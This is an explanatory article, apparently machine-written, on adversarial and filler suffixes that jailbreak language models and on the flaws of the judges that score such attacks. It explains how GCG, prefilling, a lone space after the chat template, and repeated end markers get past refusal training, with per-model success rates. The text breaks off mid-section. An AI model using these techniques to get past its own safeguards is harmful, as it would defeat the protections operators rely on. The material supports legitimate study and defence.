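# Meaningless token suffixes as triggers of jailbreaks and as a defence against them

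## Prompts, refusals and appended tokens

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, usually meaningless to a human reader, added to the end of a request to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A token is the unit of text it reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a control marker. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a computer search could find suffixes that defeat this training, sometimes even in commercial models whose inner workings they could not see.

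Other appended strings help defend against jailbreaks. A company that runs a chatbot can add the same string to every request so that the model refuses harmful ones more reliably. Developers of models and defences publish low attack success rates as evidence of robustness. Readers judging that evidence can start with the text the model receives, which includes more than the user typed.

### What the model receives

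Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the sequence and running the model again.

A conversation is also just one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, gives an example. The operator's system text, an instruction that comes before the conversation, tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software puts a marker before and after each of these texts, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. This fixed pattern of markers is the chat template. The model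 continues from the last marker and explains, in pirate English, that helicopters are not food. Without that marker, it might continue the user's message instead of replying. Templates differ even between models built on the same base model, and the wrong markers make a model perform far worse.

Suppose the user now types ten exclamation marks after the question. They go between "one sitting?" and the marker that ends the user's turn. A suffix normally sits in this position, separated from the start of the answer only by markers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that a chat user controls only the message, while the application inserts the markers. Some earlier attacks had assumed control over the very last tokens before the output, which makes an attack much easier. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's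 internal state at the markers that open its turn carries a strong signal of whether the content is harmful, which a simple linear classifier can detect.

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes an attack that departs from the usual position by adding one space after the whole template, beyond the last marker. The user of an ordinary chat window cannot do this, but someone who runs an open model on their own machine can. A careless programmer can too, since developers often document their templates poorly.

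### Why the first words of an answer matter

A base model, which has been trained only to continue web text, will continue almost any text it is given. Models learn to refuse in a second stage of training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answers people prefer; and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

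The resulting refusals usually open with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to the same instructions 68.6% of the time. This fell to 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal usually ends as one.

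Training can produce most of a chat model's visible safety by changing only the first few tokens of its answers, and Qi and colleagues found that this is largely what it had done. They compared chat models with their base versions token by token on harmful answers, and the two differed mainly at the start. They suggest that this happens partly because people who write example answers do not write ones that begin to comply and then stop. They also suggest that in reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, which is known as prefilling, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

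A chat user usually cannot write the start of the model's answer, but can look for a suffix that makes a compliant start likely. The opening words the search aims for, such as "Sure, here is", are called the target prefix. Defenders can also focus on the start of the answer, and *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites methods that guard its first two or first five tokens. The measurements above come from models of 2024 and earlier. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, but it bases this on Qi and colleagues' work, so it adds little evidence about the newest models.

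### Probability, loss and perplexity

Imagine a soup company whose chatbot has learned to refuse all requests for the soup recipe. An attacker wants its answer to begin "Sure, here is". The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(target | prompt) = p(Sure | prompt) × p(here | prompt, Sure) × p(is | prompt, Sure, here)

Say the three factors are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.008, so the chatbot would open this way less than once in a hundred tries. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

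loss = −ln P(target | prompt) = −ln 0.008 ≈ 4.83

Suppose that adding a suffix changes the factors to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is now 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. Most of the drop in loss comes from the first token, where the refusal used to begin. Searching for a suffix means looking for tokens that lower this loss.

The loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues note that a suffix amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" a likely first word. They therefore use a longer target that repeats the request, which here would be "Sure, here is the soup recipe". Even then, a low loss means only that the opening is likely, so someone still has to check the rest of the answer.

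Perplexity applies the same arithmetic to a different piece of text. The loss concerns the answer that the attacker hopes for, while perplexity, as defenders use it, concerns the string that the attacker typed. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four tokens of an ordinary phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.01 and the phrase's perplexity is about 3.2, equivalent to choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. Four random tokens with probabilities of 0.0001 each have a perplexity of 10,000. A search that only lowers the loss does not constrain perplexity, and the strings it finds tend to look like noise. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) checked two models whose training text they could inspect and found that the tokens in machine-optimised prompts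 were mostly rarer in that text than the tokens in natural prompts with the same effect.

### Four strings that look alike

Readers can't tell how a gibberish suffix was produced by looking at it, but its origin determines what a test with it can show. A filler suffix is one that nobody optimised, such as a space, a row of exclamation marks or an end marker repeated several times. A random suffix is a filler suffix drawn at random from the vocabulary or the keyboard, and it is used mainly as a control. If random strings of the same length work as well as a suffix found by a long search, the search has found nothing special.

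An adversarial suffix is one that a search procedure selected because it made a model comply, or came closer to making it comply. It differs from a random suffix in how it was selected, and the strings themselves may be indistinguishable. Someone who tries a thousand random strings and keeps the one that works has run a crude search, and that string is an adversarial suffix.

The operator, not the user, adds a defensive suffix, and its purpose is to make the model refuse harmful requests even under attack. It can be a plain instruction. It can also be gibberish, because the same kind of search runs just as well with a refusal as its target. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe one defence of this optimised sort, RPO, which uses gradients to find a protective prompt. (A gradient tells the searcher how the loss would respond to a small change in each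 part of the input.)

Melamed and colleagues use "filler" for tokens inside an optimised prompt that have little effect on what the prompt does. These tokens are different from a filler suffix.

### Who attacks whom, and with what access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user, who wants to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting text in an email or web page that the user's assistant reads during an ordinary task. The planted text might make the assistant forward private messages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses "direct prompt injection" for users who try to override the operator's instructions themselves.

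The distinction matters because researchers often test defences of both kinds together. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others injections. Search methods carry over from one problem to the other quite easily, but success rates do not, because an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as adding a person to a chat channel, that no safety training would make a model refuse.

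Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, they have its weights and internal states and can compute gradients, as anyone can with an openly released model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues split the black-box case in two, because some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens and others return only the finished text. Probabilities are much more useful to an attacker searching for a suffix, because they show whether a change to the suffix has made the target prefix more likely.

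Attackers can still use white-box methods against a closed service by optimising a suffix on an open model and trying it on the closed one. A suffix *transfers* if it works on a model for which it was not optimised, and it is *universal* if it works on many different requests. The two properties are separate, since a suffix might work on every request to one model and on none to any other. To test for universality, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests and then measured it on 100 others not used in the search.

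### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which the attack worked, according to a judge. The judge may be a rule, another model or a person, and judges make mistakes. With a perfect judge, an attack that works on 30 out of 150 requests has an ASR of 20%.

That figure still depends on how many tries the attacker had. When Zou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-2, they looked at eight answers per request and counted a success if any one of them was harmful. This is fair, since a real attacker can also try again, but it can greatly raise the success rate. An attack with a one-in-five chance of working on each independent try will work at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time.

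Small test sets add noise to the results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that the common sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With 75 successes in 150 trials, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so two defences that score 45% and 55% on such a set may not differ. Results also vary between set-ups that a competent researcher might choose in good faith. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, the search method of Zou and colleagues), on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied the version of the chat template, the numerical precision of the weights and the filter that removes strings no user could enter. The attack success rate (ASR) moved between 71% and 85%. Leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%.

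Three benchmarks recur in this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their 2023 paper, holds 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. Beyer and colleagues find its prompts repetitive and some of them ambiguous. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defences, with first results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. It also includes a trained classifier for judging outputs. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), this classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. NIST lists JailbreakBench alongside these two as a public benchmark of susceptibility to jailbreaks.

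### Searching before mid-2023

The methods used to search for such strings are older than chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a program that sorted news items by topic. Instead of trying every one-character change, it used the gradient to estimate, from a single forward and backward pass, which one would mislead the program most. Changing one letter in the word "mood" made the program move an item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looked for a fixed string that would work on any input. Adding three unrelated words to the start of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and in other experiments such triggers also worked on models that the search had not used. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues,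 2020) used the same technique to find prompts that help a model do a task. With the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review, a language model not trained to judge reviews classified 91% of them correctly, compared with 85% for a sensible prompt written by hand.

This kind of search at first seemed to fail against chat models with safety training. Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best methods available in the first half of 2023, allowing them to change up to 30 tokens. On Vicuna, the only one of their three models that had been through alignment training, the better method produced a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. The researchers then tested the attacks themselves on puzzles built with the older model GPT-2, for which a brute-force search had already found answers. The better method solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times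 as many tokens. Since the attacks missed most of the known solutions, their failure to break a model is very weak evidence that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger search would succeed, and GCG did so later that year.

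## Deciding what counts as a successful jailbreak

An answer can start as if the model will comply and still not give what the request asked for, so a person or a program has to judge the whole answer. Testers should decide how to judge answers before they try any suffix, because later choices can change the result a lot. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured this effect on 900 answers from an open model, labelled by Claude Opus 5. A model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it instead, and the labelling rules did not make clear whether that was a refusal. Bin Safi classed it as an evasion and made two more corrections to the labels. These changes raised the share of answers counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, but hardly changed the share counted as giving the harmful information, so testers must also say which of the two rates they are reporting.

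Thresholds also differ between papers, so a half-helpful answer could be a success in one and a failure in another. In *Snare* (2026), GPT-4o grades answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also used a five-point scale, but a 3, meaning some relevant information with heavy caveats, was enough. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) uses a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 and treats scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as borderline.

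### Four ways to score an answer

The cheapest method is to have a program search each answer for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and count a success if it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses such a rule as its main measure, with 30 phrases and a minimum length of ten characters. The rule is free and instant, which matters with about 215,000 answers to score.

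Target-prefix matching instead checks whether the answer begins with the search's target words. An answer can pass this check without being harmful. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that with long suffixes a model often began with "Sure" and then wrote nothing that the judge counted as harmful. Some papers call the refusal-phrase rule "prefix-based" because refusals usually come at the start of an answer, so readers need to check which rule a paper means.

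A model judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer and gives a verdict. It can be a general chat model with grading instructions, or a classifier trained on answers that people have labelled. Researchers check the other methods against human labels, although people disagree as well. The three experts who labelled answers for *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) agreed about 95% of the time.

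The soup company's chatbot is again the example, and the target prefix is "Sure, here is the soup recipe". The third answer below contains the company's real recipe.

| Answer | Refusal-phrase rule | Target-prefix rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is the soup recipe. I'm sorry, it is a company secret." | failure | success | failure |
| "People have made soup for thousands of years." | success | failure | failure |
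| "Fry two onions, add stock and simmer for an hour. It is important to note that the pot gets hot." | failure | failure | success |
| "Sure, here is the soup recipe: start with good company and a big pot." | success | success | failure |

Whether refusal-phrase matching counts the third answer as a refusal depends on which phrases are on the list. The list in *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) includes "important to note" and "helpful", which also appear in answers that comply.

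A model judge should agree with the person in all four rows, but answers like the last one cause mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices without being detected. The model began with "Certainly" but explained how to investigate a breach of one's own wallet, and a model judge scored this as a jailbreak. In another case, a model asked to advertise laundry detergent as food for children warned parents about the danger instead. Its answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so the phrase rule counted it as a success.

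### One set of outputs, two success rates

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scoring method affects the measured success rates of suffix attacks. Tan, Li and colleagues ran GCG ten times on each prompt with different random seeds, then scored the outputs both by checking for refusal phrases and by using GPT-4o as a judge. On AdvBench, the attack's success rate against the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the refusal-phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. The gaps were somewhat smaller on a set of harmful coding requests, at 27 and 17 points.

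Tan and colleagues could not use the phrase rule on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that reasons before it answers and rarely writes a standard refusal phrase. The success rate on that model was 4.0%, as judged by GPT-4o. They also tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to explore more widely. On the Llama model, the variant's success rate reached 73.6% by the phrase rule, but the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed about the same. A paper that reported only the phrase-rule results could have presented the variant as a better attack.

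Tan and colleagues had no human labels, so their results show that two measures disagree but not which one is right. Chao and colleagues had human labels and found the refusal-phrase rule far less accurate than GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o. They tested six judges on 300 answers, including 100 harmless ones chosen to look similar to harmful ones, and treated the majority vote of three experts as the truth. A false positive is an answer that the judge counts as a jailbreak but the experts do not, and a false negative is the reverse.

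| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B with a grading prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

On these answers the HarmBench classifier did clearly worse than GPT-4, although the two were about equal in the review cited earlier. It does better on its own validation set, where it agreed with people on 90.1% of 596 answers (Gao, 2026, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*). Its precision, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful, was 0.835, and its recall, the share of harmful answers that it flagged, was 0.974. Gao also gave three small chat models a short grading prompt. Their precision was similar or better, but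 their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst missed almost every jailbreak. Gao had not tuned the prompt, and a better one might have helped.

### When the answers change, so do the errors

A judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not carry over to another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and on versions that a language model had rewritten in other styles. When the answers were rewritten as stories, human labels stayed the same, but the HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 and ShieldGemma's from 0.50 to 0.70. With only 50 harmful answers, the HarmBench classifier's increase amounts to 12 answers, so its exact size is uncertain. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved all four judges. Adding harmless text had a larger effect. WildGuard, the most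 accurate of the four on the original answers, missed every harmful answer when it had harmless passages before and after it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on the outputs of real attacks. These outputs can differ from the data on which a judge was validated, because an attack can make a model write strangely, each model has its own style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. The study used 100 requests from HarmBench, four open models and five ways of prompting them, including GCG. People labelled 6,642 answers and found 1,437 harmful, about 22%. The researchers then ran four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Agreement between judges did not help much, because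 they were nearly unanimous and wrong on some requests.

These results come from hard cases. The labellers saw only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which excluded ordinary refusals that are easy to score. The judges would look much better if all outputs were included. But an attack success rate is calculated from the number of flagged answers, and most of the flagged answers here were harmless.

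Judges also miss jailbreaks, and high overall agreement can hide this. Bin Safi had eight models sort the same 900 answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used it 128 times. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers. Gemini labelled 644 of them as refusals, so a program that always wrote "refusal" would have agreed with Gemini on 71.6%.

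Llama had labelled most of the missing answers "evasion". The grading instructions listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion, and several of the attacks presented a request as part of a story or a piece of history. None of the nine attack types was a suffix found by search, so the error may be smaller for gibberish suffixes. Larger judges, including Claude Opus 5, avoided the problem, but on the first set the highest compliance rate among them was still twice the lowest. Human readers labelled a sample of that set and put compliance at 27.1%, compared with 16.5% for Gemini on the same answers. Bin Safi proposes reporting how often each judge used each label, which makes a zero for "compliance" easy to see and requires no human labels.

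Davis and colleagues report the widest spread in success rates for a suffix attack. They scored I-GCG, a descendant of GCG, using the same grading prompt with three small judge models, and the success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. They propose breaking the judgement into smaller steps. A model sees only the answer and writes the request that the answer would satisfy. Another query produces five decoys, which are similar requests for something slightly different. The judge then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn and decides which of the two, if either, asks for the same thing as the original request. The answer counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. This method cut the spread on I-GCG from 82 percentage points to 12. It misses some real jailbreaks, because a partial answer may not reveal enough to reconstruct the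 request.

### Correcting a reported rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true success rate and the rate a judge will report on average:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts it labels as successes. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. If the true jailbreak rate is 50%, the errors cancel and the measured rate is also 50%. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate is 0.045 + 0.095 = 14%. The measured rate would be 10% even for a model that was never jailbroken, so false positives inflate results most for the best-defended models.

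Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives but does not add back the jailbreaks the judge missed. The precision has to come from the same attack on the same model, because it varies with the true jailbreak rate. In the example, precision is 90% when the true rate is 50%, but only 32% (0.045 out of 0.14) when the true rate is 5%.

A judge that makes different errors on two equally safe models can also make one look less safe than the other. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaks succeed 50% of the time on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. They suggest that gibberish suffixes may inflate measured success rates this way, by confusing the model into giving odd answers that judges misread as harmful. They cite an earlier judge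 that flagged answers containing only an end marker.

### Noise from the rest of the test

The judge is the last stage of a test, and Beyer and colleagues find problems at every earlier stage, starting with the requests. Researchers often test on a subset of a public dataset, sometimes as few as 40 requests, without explaining how they chose it. A defence trained on similar requests will look stronger than it is. Some requests are also harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without having been jailbroken.

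The attack's settings can also cause problems. Llama 2 starts every answer with a blank token that is missing from the displayed text. If the tester's target prefix leaves it out, the search wastes effort making the model skip it. When Beyer and colleagues corrected this, GCG's success rate on the 7B chat model rose from 63% to 91%. A tester who had made the mistake would have overestimated the model's robustness. Targets that begin with "Sure, here" cause a similar problem, since some models rarely open an answer that way even when they comply. The chat template and the numerical precision of the weights matter too, as the figures given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show.

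Most tests have the model pick the most probable token at each step, but deployed chatbots usually sample. A model can look safe in such tests and still give harmful answers in a noticeable share of samples.

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers. The judges' success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the attack, and by up to 24 depending on the model. They also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of the chart, an automated judge found that o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in a thousand. When humans labelled the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce. They advise anyone who proposes a new attack or defence to check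 about 100 answers by hand.

Beyer and colleagues also give reasons not to worry too much about small tests and imperfect metrics. Small, quick tests let more people try more ideas, and image generation advanced rapidly despite criticism of its metrics. This argument is fair when an effect is large, but much weaker when the claim is that a defence has reduced the jailbreak success rate to a few percent.

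### How many requests and how many tries

Suppose an attack works on 6 of 100 requests and the judge makes no mistakes. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works well for small counts, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.06, n is 100 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The centre is 0.076 and the half-width is 0.048, so the interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%. A second defence that let through 10 of the same 100 requests might be just as good.

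An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent requests would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A test with no successes in 100 requests is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 500 requests, that limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures apply only to the attack tested, and one designed against the particular defence may succeed much more often.

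Repeated tries create a different problem. Take a judge with a false-positive rate of only 2% and a model that refuses every time. If the attacker makes 50 independent attempts on one request, the chance that the judge flags at least one of the refusals is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The test would then falsely report a success on about 64 of every 100 requests. For a GCG run that judges an answer after each of 250 steps, the false success rate would reach 99%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a judge that scores one refusal correctly will probably score a nearly identical one correctly too. The real inflation should therefore be smaller, but it can still change how attacks rank. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested but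 the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. A search that uses a judge's score as its objective may end up exploiting that judge's errors, so a different judge should score the results.

Reading the flagged answers is the simplest protection. A tester can stop at the first real jailbreak and count the request as broken.

### Two controls

The first control is the same set of requests with no suffix, because some models answer some harmful requests anyway. The control needs as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes unlikely tokens much more common than usual. Their judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 tries, but had compared it with a baseline of a single try.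 The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of that method's apparent advantage came from the extra tries.

The second control is a random suffix with the same number of tokens as the adversarial one, in the same position. Any suffix lengthens the prompt and separates the request from the start of the answer, which alone may change what the model does. Suppose that, with one try per request, a chatbot complies with 4 of 100 harmful requests with no suffix, 9 with a random suffix and 30 with an adversarial one. The search for an adversarial suffix then accounts for about 21 of the 30 successes. The difference between 4 and 9 is small enough to be chance. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* makes this kind of comparison on requests whose answers already have a harmful opening, and finds that most GCG suffixes raise the success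 rate more than random ones do.

Drawing a new random string for each request is better than reusing one, which might happen to be unusually good or bad. The random strings should obey the same restrictions as the search, such as a ban on control markers. The judge, the template and the sampling settings have to stay the same in all three conditions. The random-suffix control can then also reveal some of the judge's errors, since random suffixes may provoke confused answers too, and the tester will see if the judge flags many of those as harmful.

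## Starting with suffixes that nobody optimised

Anyone testing how well a model withstands suffixes should start with filler, which takes almost no effort to try. If filler already breaks the model's refusals, a later success with an optimised suffix is much weaker evidence that the search helped.

A search can do worse than filler. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* describes running GCG for 100 steps on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, with a one-token suffix. Of the five tokens the search chose most often, the letter "e" worked best, succeeding on 81% of harmful requests. A space in the same position worked on all of them. GCG is badly suited to such short suffixes because it keeps switching between tokens instead of settling on one. But a tester who had run only the search might have credited the 81% to optimisation.

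### A space after the template

The researchers found the effect of the space through an error in another experiment. They then tested 14 open models from 2023 and 2024 on 100 AdvBench requests, adding one space after the marker that opens the model's turn. They counted every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. In a check by hand, this rule was right for 74 of 80 answers. The table gives the results for 11 of the models.

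| Model | Harmful answers, no space | Harmful answers, with space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

With the space added, success rates on the affected models ranged from about 20% to 100%, but the rates without it, in the first column, matter just as much. Falcon answered most of the requests even without the space, and MPT's rise of six points could be chance. Adding the space took Vicuna and the first Llama from refusing almost every request to answering almost every one.

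*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* traces the effect to the way tokenizers split text. A tokenizer usually joins a space to the word that follows it, so a space is rarely a separate token. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed at least 96% of lone spaces with five of the six tokenizers tested, and 53% with Falcon's. When an answer starts with a lone space, the model may therefore continue with "1" and write a numbered list of instructions. The template probably contributes too, because safety training uses one exact format and so doesn't train the model to refuse after a stray space.

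This explanation fits some models better than others. With the space added, Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna began 98%, 97% and 82% of their answers with a number, and none of them did so without it. Falcon, ChatGLM and the first Llama never began with a number, yet the space also raised their rates of harmful answers. The space greatly changed which tokens all the affected models were most likely to write first, but it hardly changed them for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

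Llama 2 is probably immune because its answers normally begin with a space token. The added space only supplies what the model was about to write, so it still refuses. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, but put a space token in front of each example for one copy. The space attack then worked on 99% of requests to the ordinary copy and 23% of requests to the copy trained with spaces, which remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks. Llama 3 does not begin its answers with a space, so its immunity needs another explanation.

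The researchers also tested two commercial models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through interfaces that allow prefilling. A space did not help the attack on either model, but the character "1" raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 28% on Claude and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that a list is hard to turn into a refusal.

### Repeated end markers

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) put the filler inside the user's message by appending copies of the end-of-sequence marker, a control token that shows where a text ends. They named the method BOOST and tested it on 12 open models from 2023 and 2024 with 128 AdvBench requests. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it contained no refusal phrase and ChatGPT judged that it answered the harmful question. This check agreed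 with manual inspection 92% of the time.

Most of the tests combined the markers with an existing attack. Adding ten markers to GCG raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat. On one version of Vicuna, where GCG already succeeded nearly every time, the gain was 1.8 points. GPTFuzzer, a black-box method that searches for jailbreak templates, gained more than 20 points on the 7B Llama.

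Yu and colleagues also sent the requests with no other attack, adding from 1 to 19 markers and counting a success if any number of markers worked. The success rate rose from 0% to 71% on Vicuna-1.5-7B and from 1% to 69% on Tulu-2-7B, but only to 9% on Llama-2-7B and 5% on Llama-3-8B. These figures overstate the method's effect because they compare up to 19 tries with one. The result also depends on the number of markers, since in one example five worked and six failed. The GCG and GPTFuzzer results are better evidence because the number of markers was fixed in advance.

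A control experiment suggests that the choice of token matters. With GPTFuzzer on Gemma-2B-IT, end markers helped the attack most, and the markers for the start of a text and for an unknown token helped a little. Padding markers, commas, common words and rare tokens did not help or made the attack worse. The experiment tested only one attack on one small model, so other models may respond to different tokens.

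To see what the markers do inside a model, Yu and colleagues wrote 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ by a word or so, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making soap. They compared the requests' hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text at each of its layers. The harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups in chat models with safety training but were mixed together in the base versions. Adding end markers moved each group towards the other, clearly in Llama-2-7B and more weakly in Gemma-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that the marker's own representation lies near the boundary between the groups, which would explain why one marker too many can bring the refusal back. They also found, in a single attention head in one layer, that Llama 2 gave the markers little attention compared with a GCG suffix, so the markers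 were less likely to distract it from the question.

### Random characters in batches of 25

Unlike spaces and end markers, random characters have no particular role in a model's training, so they are a better test of whether any disturbance is enough to trigger a jailbreak. Researchers who study how suffixes work use them as a control for the same reason. Some defences also use random edits to damage adversarial suffixes.

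Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested 17 open models from 2023 and 2024, including versions with extra safety training. They made 25 randomly altered versions of each of 450 harmful requests. Some alterations inserted a random string at the end, at the beginning or somewhere in the middle. Others changed, inserted or deleted single characters throughout the request. Each alteration was limited to 5% of the request's length, so a 100-character request received a five-character suffix. The models always picked the most probable next token, so any variation in the answers came from the alterations.

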